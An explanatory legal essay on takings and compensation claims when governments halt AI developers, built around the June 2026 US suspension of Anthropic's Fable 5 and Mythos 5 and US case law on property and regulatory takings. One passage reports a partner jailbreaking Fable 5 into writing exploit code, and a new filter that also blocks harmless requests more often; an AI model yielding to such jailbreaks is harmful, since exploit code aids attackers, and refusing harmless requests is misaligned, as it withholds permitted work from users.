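# Compensation and Takings Claims When Governments Halt AI Developers

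## What is a halt order, and what would a developer lose?

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training, using or supplying an AI model. A government may issue one under a law written for AI or under a much older law, as the US government did in June 2026 when it issued an order against the developer Anthropic under export rules. Such an order can cost a company large sums within days, even if the company has broken no law. Courts have considered whether the public should pay for such losses for well over a century, in disputes about breweries, coal mines and diseased trees. In the United States, the main legal text is the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution. In most of Europe, it is Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1).

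### What stops when a model stops

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To train one, a developer runs a huge body of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's output. The learned numbers are called the model weights. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers and sell customers the model's answers rather than the weights. A customer sends a prompt over the internet, often through an API (a channel that lets one program call another), and receives the answer the same way.

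A stop during training leaves idle chips that the developer has already committed to pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic arranges its long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and may book the cost before the matching revenue arrives. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), citing the company's amended share prospectus, puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion, or about $54 million a day, on capacity rented at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. An order against one model would not waste all of this capacity, because the same chips can train or run another model, but an order against all training above some size might waste most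 of it.

The half-trained model is a separate loss. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a month's pause mainly delays the work. If the ban is permanent, all the money spent on that run has gone to research the company cannot sell.

Once a model is on the market, a halt order cuts off its sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, roughly $184 million a day across all its products. A halt also harms customers. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that had built the models into sales platforms and coding tools to expect interruptions, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If a supply contract does not excuse a failure that the government caused, those customers can claim against the supplier for breach.

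The developer's lead over its rivals is the hardest loss to price. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. In a market that moves this fast, customers who switch during a three-month ban may never come back, and a court would have to guess how many would have stayed without it.

### From a request to a seizure

Governments have several ways to stop a model, and they differ in how much they leave in the company's hands.

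- In an informal request, officials ask the company to stop or hold back, and the company may decline.
- Under a licence requirement, the company may go on only with a permit, which officials can refuse or delay.
- A suspension stops the company for a set time, or until it mends a fault.
- A withdrawal takes the model off the market for good, though the company keeps the weights.
- A deletion order makes the company destroy the weights and every copy.
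- In a seizure, the government takes the weights, the computers or the company itself.

A government request to pause is not a halt order, because it isn't binding. A company that pauses on request will have trouble showing later that the government took anything from it. In the summer of 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December about recent advances in cryptography, they announced restricted access to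 the findings and new safeguards, but no pause.

The distinction between a request and an order is less clear when officials are ready to issue an order if the developer refuses. According to the government's account of June 2026, officials first asked Anthropic to fix its model or withdraw it, and used a legal power only after the company refused. A developer that had agreed would have suffered much the same loss but had a weaker claim to compensation, which gives companies a reason to wait for an order.

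A government also does not issue a halt order when it stops buying a developer's products. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the court fight that followed over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a national security risk. That dispute concerns the government as a customer, and Anthropic remained free to sell to everyone else.

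The takings clause applies most easily to seizure. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) notes that American governments can take almost any private property, from land to patents to company stock, if they pay for it. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, so the government would pay $200 million for the whole company or $102 million for a controlling 51%. Porcaro argues that control of Anthropic could cost even less relative to the company's value, because two special classes of share carry control but no claim on profits. He concedes that a court might be sceptical of this, and thinks minority shareholders would have an easier case if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running.

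### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order allowing federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary for developers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

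The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for everyone that night and left its older models on sale.

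The government had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Only a total shutdown would guarantee compliance. This difference between the order's wording and its effect could matter in a compensation claim. Government lawyers could argue that Anthropic lost American sales because it had failed to build a nationality check, and Anthropic could answer that nobody can build one in an evening.

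Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the stated legal basis, which became public on 16 June when Bloomberg published the letter. The department used an "is informed" notice, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The June order was therefore formally a licence requirement, though it worked as a suspension. Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which deals with military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

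The essay argues that export controls probably do not cover access to a chatbot. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department's own earlier guidance treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay calls this reply weak because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favorable to the government and called the legal framework at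 least facially plausible. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides agreed on little about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. Sacks described the result as making a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In one case, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code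 that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's later tests found that every model it tried could write the same code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's account is far more detailed, but Anthropic wanted its product back. It also changed the product by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often.

Commerce retreated in two steps. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, while Fable 5 stayed off. On the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that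 this came after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list includes earlier government access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued older cooperation, but the only concessions Anthropic made public were from the company to the government.

### What it cost Anthropic

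Neither of Anthropic's two statements about the order mentions compensation. The company said it disagreed with the order and wanted access restored. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. One customer sued on 23 June over the legality of the suspension.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, gives no figure for the cost of the June restrictions. It says Anthropic described them to investors and warned that similar measures could recur and damage its reputation. The report mentions possible "material revenue losses" only once, after its account of the Pentagon dispute in February. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company later blamed a third-quarter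 operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing and also cited a donation-matching programme. She does not list the suspension among the causes.

Anthropic's total revenue during the 18-day suspension sets an outer limit on its loss. Almost all of those days fell in the second quarter, when it took in about $11.6 billion, an average of $127 million a day. Allowing for faster sales by June, its revenue over the suspension was therefore between $2 billion and $3 billion. The loss was surely a small part of that, since every other model stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Over the whole quarter, revenue grew by about 144% and operating profit was $974 million. A claimant with those accounts would find it hard to prove what it had lost.

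Anthropic also had reasons to settle quickly. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Semafor observed at the time how hard that is with a key product off the market. Investors would struggle to claim they were surprised. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone investing in these companies should have seen government intervention coming, and government lawyers could quote that remark against a developer.

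### Three routes to money

A developer in Anthropic's position could look for payment in three places, and each starts from a different view of the order.

A developer can accept that the order was lawful and still ask for compensation by arguing that the government has taken its property. The takings clause reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". It protects owners against paying alone for something that benefits everyone. It does not stop the government from taking property, and it does not define "taken". A government that seizes a model's weights has plainly taken something, but it is much less certain that a government has done so if it leaves the weights on the company's servers and forbids their use.

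If the order was unlawful, the developer's claim is for damages, meaning money for the loss that a wrongful act caused. The claim could rest on the doubts about whether remote access is an export, or on a complaint that officials acted out of spite or skipped a required step. But proving the order unlawful may get it lifted without producing any money, because governments are often immune from damages even when they lose in court.

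The third possibility is a promise in the statute itself to pay compensation. A legislature that gives officials the power to halt a model can also require the treasury to compensate those affected, and can set who qualifies and how much they receive. The company then has to show only that it meets the terms. Drafters of the AI shutdown bills that followed the June episode had to decide whether to include such a promise.

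European law recognises the same three routes, but its basic text is looser. A1P1 entitles every "natural or legal person" to "the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions", so it expressly covers companies. The state may deprive owners of their possessions in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and may control the use of property in the general interest. The word "compensation" does not appear in the text, but the European Court of Human Rights has introduced it through case law, by asking whether a measure strikes a fair balance or puts an excessive burden on one owner.

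## Which of a developer's assets count as property in US law?

The takings clause covers only "private property", so an American court first asks whether the developer had a property interest. Many claims fail at this step. If the developer had such an interest, the court then asks whether the government took it. Judges look for property interests in other law, mostly state law, because the Constitution doesn't create them. A company can suffer an enormous loss without losing anything that legally counts as property.

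Chips, buildings and land are easily classed as property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over a federal scheme that made growers hand over part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court confirmed that the government must pay when it takes possession of movable goods, just as it must for land. But a halt order leaves the developer in possession of its machines. The sums the developer has promised to pay for further computing are debts, which are not the debtor's property. An order that stops the income needed to pay those debts could ruin the company without the government taking possession of any of its chips.

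### Model weights as trade secrets

Weights are harder to classify because neither copyright nor patent law fits them well. Copyright requires a human author (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*), but weights are produced by a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, and an abstract idea such as a new algorithm doesn't qualify. Most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how, which rarely produce an invention that specific.

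That leaves trade secret law, which protects information that a company has actually kept secret and that gives it an advantage because competitors lack it, according to *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026). Weights on guarded servers meet both conditions, and so can methods of choosing and cleaning training data. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection for them.

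The Supreme Court has considered a taking of trade secrets only once, in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a Missouri company that invented and sold pesticides, had to register each product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States, and hand over data on its health, safety and environmental effects. In 1978 Congress changed the registration law so that the EPA could use one company's data to assess a rival's application, and could disclose safety data to the public even if that revealed trade secrets. Monsanto sued, and the Court held that the takings clause protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property, even though they are intangible.

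*Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (Torruella, 2002) recounts that the justices then sorted Monsanto's data by submission date. Before 1972, the law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it, and disclosing data submitted then was not a taking. From 1972 to 1978, Congress expressly forbade the EPA to reveal trade secrets, so Monsanto could rely on that guarantee, and disclosing data from this period could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules when it submitted its data and could not complain when the EPA followed them. The data was already property under Missouri law, and the federal guarantee made it reasonable for Monsanto to rely on secrecy.

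The EPA threatened Monsanto's power to keep others from using its data. The Court located the value of a trade secret in that power, and thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the disclosed data to develop products or to register them abroad. A halt order leaves the weights secret but bars the company from using them. On the most natural reading, such an order takes nothing that *Monsanto* protected. The developer would have to argue instead that the ban on use went too far, which courts usually judge by the three-factor Penn Central test.

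The developer can reply that information counts as a trade secret only if secrecy makes it valuable, and that a secret nobody may ever use is worth very little. This argument has some force against a permanent ban on running a model at all, but much less against a suspension of sales, during which the company can still use the model for its own research.

If officials obtained the weights for safety testing under a promise of secrecy and then passed them to a rival, the developer would be in the same position as Monsanto was with the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978. A deletion order destroys the secret without revealing it to anyone, a situation *Monsanto* doesn't settle.

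### Secrets as the price of selling

In a 1996 law, Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients, in order of quantity, as a condition of sale. The state could publish a list if that "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their secret formulas. They had failed to work out each other's formulas by chemical analysis, and the lists would have made that much easier. The companies never challenged a similar Texas law, which kept trade secrets confidential.

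In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for New England blocked the Massachusetts law 2–1, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Torruella applied the Penn Central balancing test. According to Musser, the other judge thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and is therefore a taking without any balancing. Holland & Knight (2004) point out that the dissenter agreed with Torruella about the test, so two of the three judges preferred balancing. The companies won an injunction but no money. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court held that the state could not require companies to disclose their trade secrets as a condition of selling a legal product, because the state offered no substantial benefit in return.

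*Reilly* would help an AI developer if officials allowed it to resume selling a halted model only after it published details that rivals could use to rebuild the model. It helps much less against a plain halt, which stops sales but does not require the developer to disclose its trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI is now testing a similar argument on training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the datasets' sources or owners, their size and whether they contain copyrighted material. The law has no exception for trade secrets and covers models released since January 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. The company argued that California was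 appropriating its secrets outright or, failing that, regulating them so harshly as to amount to a taking.

Hattingh expected the appropriation claim to fail, and knew of nobody who had won such a claim over a trade secret. A company can admit that it filters its data without revealing how. He considered the claim of excessive regulation more conventional, but doubted that a summary would do xAI much harm.

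On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically qualify (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but he complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November but had issued no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Developers must still publish summaries of their training data.

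The ruling is preliminary and concerns disclosure, but it also suggests a risk for developers in halt cases. A developer can identify its weights down to the exact file, but it will have more trouble claiming its "methods" or its "research lead" unless it can tell the court precisely what those are.

### Patents and copyrights

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but does not entitle the owner to use it where another law forbids that use. A halt order therefore leaves a developer's patent rights largely unchanged, although the patents may earn less.

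It is also unclear whether the takings clause covers patents. Zoltek owned a patent on a method of making carbon-fibre sheets and said that a contractor had used it to build the F-22 fighter for the US government. A federal statute lets patent owners sue the government for such use but excludes claims that arise abroad. Because some of the work had taken place in Japan, Zoltek also claimed a taking. In *Zoltek v. United States* (2006), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal takings cases, held that a patent owner cannot bring a constitutional claim for infringement by the government. In 2012, the same court found that the statute did cover Zoltek's claim, set aside its earlier decision and left the constitutional question open.

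The Supreme Court added to the doubt in *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018). It described patents as public franchises, or privileges granted by the government, and allowed an executive agency to cancel them without a trial. But the majority also warned against concluding that patents fall outside the takings clause. Musser notes that scholars have argued for decades about whether the clause covers patents, without reaching a consensus.

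Copyright can protect code that people wrote, even if it doesn't protect the weights. It is also unclear whether the Takings Clause protects copyright. In *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021), the Texas Supreme Court assumed that a copyright is property, but held that a state university's unauthorized use of a photograph was not automatically a taking. A developer's copyright claim against a halt order looks weaker still, because the order doesn't involve copying the code.

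### Contracts, goodwill and expected profits

Contracts are property, so the government must pay if it takes one over, but it usually owes nothing if it only makes a contract impossible to perform. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, before any delivery, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output of plate and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia sued for compensation. The Court rejected the claim because the government had ended the contract by requisitioning the steel, without taking over the contract itself.

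Omnia was the customer, so the decision applies most directly to businesses that have built products on a halted model. It is nearly as unfavorable to the developer. When a halt order stops a developer from serving its subscribers, the government doesn't take over the contracts and collect the fees. The order also makes the developer's agreements to rent computing power less useful, but the government doesn't take those over either. The answer could change if the government ordered a developer to drop its customers and give their computing capacity to a federal agency. The developer could then point to something the government had acquired, though under *Omnia* the customers still could not.

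Expected profits have an even weaker claim to being property. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a New Jersey bank complained that a Florida state agency had made false claims about the agency's competing savings plan. The Supreme Court said that a business's assets are property, including its goodwill (roughly, the value of its reputation and customer relationships), but that the activity of doing business and making a profit is not. The case concerned the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of property rather than a taking, but government lawyers would surely cite it. The lead over rivals that a developer loses during a halt looks much more like a prospect of profit than an asset.

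### Permits and foreign markets

Some property is valuable only because the government permits a particular use of it. In 1989 the federal firearms bureau suspended and then revoked Mitchell Arms's permits to import semi-automatic rifles because it had decided that the rifles were not suited to sport. The company claimed that it had lost the American market for its guns. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that owning a rifle doesn't include a right to import and sell it in the United States. The company's expectation of doing so depended entirely on the permits, in a field that the federal government already regulated heavily, so there was no property to take.

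The same court went further in *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004). The company had bought and refitted a huge trawler to catch mackerel and herring off the Atlantic coast, and the fisheries service had given it permits. Within months Congress cancelled the permits and barred ships of that size. The trial court awarded the company about $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed the award. It held that owning a ship does not include a right to fish in federal waters, where Congress had asserted control over the fish in 1976, long before the purchase. The permits only gave the company permission to fish and were not property.

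For an AI developer, these cases matter most when an order concerns foreign customers. Congress has controlled foreign trade since the founding, and the Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with other nations. If the June 2026 order was lawful, Anthropic would have struggled to show any property in its sales to foreigners. It would have a stronger claim for its American sales. Congress has declared fishing in federal waters a privilege but has never done so for running a large model on one's own computers, and a developer could argue that using what it owns is an ordinary part of ownership.

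### When an interest vests

An interest vests when a company holds it as of right rather than merely hoping for it. The trade secret in a model's weights exists as soon as training produces them, and a half-trained model probably qualifies too. Before training, the developer has no model, though its designs, code and prepared data may themselves be trade secrets. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts are unlikely to recognise a developer's interest in a model that doesn't yet exist. They add that money already spent could still support an expectation, so a law should specify the stage at which any entitlement begins. However, the trawler case shows that spending alone does not create property.

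A licensing regime in force before training starts would considerably weaken a later claim. The developer would create its weights knowing that it needed permission to use them and that officials could withdraw that permission. Its position would resemble that of Monsanto after 1978, or of American Pelagic with its permits. Mark and Scher recommend rules that apply from the earliest stage of a model's design. They also recommend licences that lapse unless renewed, because an indefinite licence might create an indefinite entitlement.

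This argument has limits. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to hold that owners who acquire property after a rule takes effect can never win a takings claim over it, because a state could then "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". *Reilly* shows that a government cannot always make a company give up property in return for access to the market. In *Horne*, officials cited *Monsanto* to argue that growers had accepted the raisin scheme by choosing to sell raisins. The Court answered that permission to sell a hazardous chemical is a benefit to which the government may attach conditions, while selling raisins is not. A developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product, and the government would compare it to a pesticide. The government's position is stronger if the licence requires the developer only to accept that permission may end, and not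 to hand over its secrets.

None of this helps the government much with models that companies trained before any such law existed. Hattingh argues, fairly, that AI developers could not reasonably expect a new industry to stay unregulated. But he was writing about a requirement to disclose summaries of training data, and expecting a disclosure rule is very different from expecting a ban.

### Due process is a different question

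A developer that loses a licence may also complain that officials acted unfairly. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. This claim is about how the government acted and is separate from a takings claim, so a developer can win one and lose the other. Under the takings clause, the government may owe compensation even if it followed every proper step.

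"Property" has a wider meaning in due process cases. Mark and Scher start from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a state university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" and had none once the year was over. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without a hearing on whether he might be liable. Mark and Scher infer that a government may have to hear an AI company before it ends a licence, unless the danger is imminent. For example, the Court has let officials seize diseased food before holding a hearing. A licence for an AI model could therefore entitle its holder to a hearing under *Bell* but not to compensation under *American Pelagic*. Mark and Scher do not analyse takings, but they warn that the government may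 still have to pay for restricting a model's release because of the money invested in it.

| Asset | Status under the takings clause | Leading authority |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Property while secret, but a halt order leaves the secret intact | *Monsanto* (1984) |
| Training data and methods | Property if secret and specific; xAI has not yet shown that broad summaries qualify | *Monsanto*; xAI ruling (March 2026) |
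| Chips and data centres | Property, but the owner keeps possession | *Horne* (2015) |
| Patents | Uncertain | *Zoltek* (2006, set aside 2012); *Oil States* (2018) |
| Copyright in code | Uncertain | *Jim Olive Photography* (Texas, 2021) |
| Customer and computing contracts | Property, but frustrating a contract does not take it | *Omnia* (1923) |
| Goodwill | Property as a business asset | *College Savings Bank* (1999) |
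| Expected profits | Not property on their own | *College Savings Bank* |
| Permits and licences | Usually not property if the government can revoke them | *American Pelagic* (2004) |
| Access to foreign markets | Not property | *Mitchell Arms* (1993); *Buttfield* (1904) |

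## When does a halt order become a taking?

Once a developer has shown that it owned something, a court must decide whether the government took it. The court first asks whether the government seized or occupied the property, because a government that takes possession must pay whatever its reasons. If the government only restricted the property's use, the court asks whether the restriction eliminated all of the property's value. If some value remains, the court applies the Penn Central test, which is much more favorable to the government. Courts would probably apply this test to an ordinary halt order.

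### Seizure and occupation

In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), a landlord objected to a New York law that made her accept a cable television box on the roof of her apartment building. The box was small and the law arguably did some public good, but the Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a per se taking, meaning that the owner wins without a court weighing the law's harms against its benefits. The Court also rejected the argument that she could avoid the box by no longer renting out the building.

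In *Horne*, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to movable goods. The government had ordered growers to hand over 47% of their raisins in one season and 30% in the next, free of charge. Growers kept a right to any net proceeds, which were zero in one of those years. When Marvin Horne's family refused to hand over any raisins, the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the raisins they withheld, plus just over $200,000 for disobeying the order. The Court held that the demand was a per se taking and that the family did not have to pay the fine.

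In Horne v. Department of Agriculture, the Hornes conceded that the government could have banned the sale of raisins without committing a per se taking, and this concession matters more to AI developers than the result. Government lawyers found it strange that the family conceded this but objected to a milder scheme that took only part of the crop. The Supreme Court answered that a seizure and a limit on production might cost a grower the same, but that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends". An order to stop serving a model therefore falls outside the per se rule, however much it costs, as long as the developer keeps its weights and machines.

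The legal scholar Echeverria justifies the distinction in the UC Davis Law Review by arguing that an appropriation exploits citizens for the government's own purposes and an occupation intrudes on their privacy. A halt order does neither, because officials want the model switched off and would not use it themselves.

Seizing a developer's chips or the only copy of its model weights would almost certainly be an appropriation. If officials copied the weights and left the original, the developer would have to rely on its right to keep a trade secret from others. An order to give a federal agency computing time is a less certain case. Anthropic agreed to provide some in June 2026. If the Commerce Department had demanded it as a condition of returning to the market, the company could have cited *Horne*, in which the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a privilege. Government lawyers would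 reply that *Horne* concerned specific, identifiable goods, and that computing time is a service.

A deletion order is harder to classify. The government acquires nothing, but the developer loses the rights to possess, use and sell its weights, the same rights the growers lost in their raisins. Courts have treated the permanent flooding of land as a taking since the 1870s, even when nobody wanted the land for anything else. But in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the federal appeals court for Maryland and its neighbours rejected a takings claim over banned rapid-fire trigger devices. Maryland had made it a crime to keep most of them, but had not required owners to hand them to the state or to anyone else.

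Officials who check that a model stays off could commit a taking even if the halt itself isn't one. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a per se taking, according to the Federalist Society's *California Regulation Ruled an Uncompensated Taking in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*. The same reasoning might cover inspectors stationed in a data centre, though Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation Granting Access* notes that the majority dismissed worries about health and safety inspections, because governments typically require such access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration. A developer that has never needed a licence hasn't accepted that condition, so it would have a better claim. Its claim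 would be stronger still if the government permanently attached its own shut-off device to the servers, since that resembles the cable box in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982).

### The Sanders plan

A 2026 proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders shows what appropriating an AI company might look like. The federal government would take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers through what he called a "one-time 50 percent tax". Sanders argued that the companies had built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment.

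In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that taking half the stock of AI firms would plainly be a taking. Stock is private property, and taking only half of it is no defence, since in *Loretto* even a cable box on a roof counted as a taking. Somin also argues that calling the plan a tax would not change this, because a government could then take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. He admits that the line between a tax and a taking is sometimes fuzzy, but thinks that Sanders's open aim of gaining control makes the plan a taking. Somin opposes government ownership on principle, and no court has considered such a plan, but his main point follows easily from the cases.

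He finds it "less obviously unconstitutional" for a government to get its shares by threatening regulation or offering subsidies. The distinction between acquiring a business and restricting it can produce odd results. Under the Sanders plan, a company's models would keep running and its shareholders would keep half of the business. A permanent ban on the company's only model could leave shareholders with far less, but their claim would be much weaker because the government would have acquired nothing.

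### Total loss of value

Until 1922, lawyers generally thought that the takings clause covered only appropriation or its equivalent. That year, in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon*, a dispute over a law against mining coal beneath houses, the Supreme Court held that a regulation is also a taking if it "goes too far", but it didn't define "too far".

The Supreme Court set one firm rule in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). A government must pay when its regulation denies an owner all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing principles of property or nuisance law already ruled out that use. Lucas had bought two lots on a barrier island in 1986, planning to build family homes like those next door. Two years later the state barred him from building any permanent habitable structure on them.

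A developer would struggle to bring its model under this rule, because *Lucas* concerned land. The Court said that owners of personal property (roughly, everything except land and buildings) should expect less protection. It reasoned that states have traditionally kept tight control over commerce, so these owners ought to know that a new regulation might make their property worthless. The Supreme Court repeated this point in *Horne*, but explained that it applied to regulation, not seizure.

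The Court qualified this remark, saying it held "at least" where the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A developer's lawyers would surely quote that qualification, because a model has other uses, such as writing software or designing its successor. But the argument helps only against an order that forbids running the model at all. If an order bans only sales, the model can still do useful work inside the company, so it hasn't lost all its value.

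The Court cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) to support its remark. In that case, traders owned Native American artefacts made partly from the feathers of eagles and other birds. They had acquired the feathers lawfully, before federal law protected the birds, but federal rules later banned their sale. The Court found no taking, even though the traders lost the most profitable use of their stock, because they could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. It compared ownership to a bundle of rights and held that destroying one strand is not a taking when the owner keeps the rest.

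A developer barred from supplying its model to customers is in much the same position as the traders in *Allard*. It keeps the weights and can run them for its own purposes. But it is worse off in one respect, because it usually can't let outsiders use the model for free either. No Supreme Court decision settles whether this difference is enough to distinguish *Allard*.

Data centres are land and buildings, so *Lucas* could apply to them directly. But a data centre barred from running one model can run another, or its owner can rent out the chips. A court would find a total loss only if the order banned nearly every worthwhile kind of computing on the site. Even a landowner who loses 95% of a property's value may recover nothing, according to a suggestion in *Lucas* that the Supreme Court repeated in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017).

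### Economic impact and the denominator

The Penn Central test takes its name from the railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal in New York. The company wanted to build an office tower on top of the station, and the city refused permission because the station was a protected landmark. In *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court found no taking. It considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the city had interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. The Court has never said how much weight each factor carries.

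Economic impact is the easiest of these to put into numbers:

loss = (value before the order − value after it) ÷ value before the order

The difficulty is choosing which property to value. Lawyers call this the denominator problem, because the value of that property is the denominator when a court calculates the fraction of value lost. In *Penn Central*, the company argued that the city had taken all of its air rights, meaning the right to build above the station. The Court measured the loss against the whole site, where the station was still operating.

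*Murr* is the Court's fullest treatment of the problem. Four siblings owned two adjacent lots on the St. Croix River in Wisconsin and wanted to sell one to pay for moving the cabin on the other. They couldn't, because local rules treated neighbouring lots with the same owner as a single property if they had too little buildable land. The state's appraiser valued the lots at $698,300 together under the rules and $771,000 as two separate building plots, a loss of about 9%. The family argued that only the lot they wanted to sell should count. Their own appraiser valued it at $40,000 if nobody could build on it. Subtracting the other lot's value from the state's $771,000 suggests that it would have been worth about $398,000 as a building plot. That makes the loss about 90%, though this rough calculation mixes the two sides' figures.

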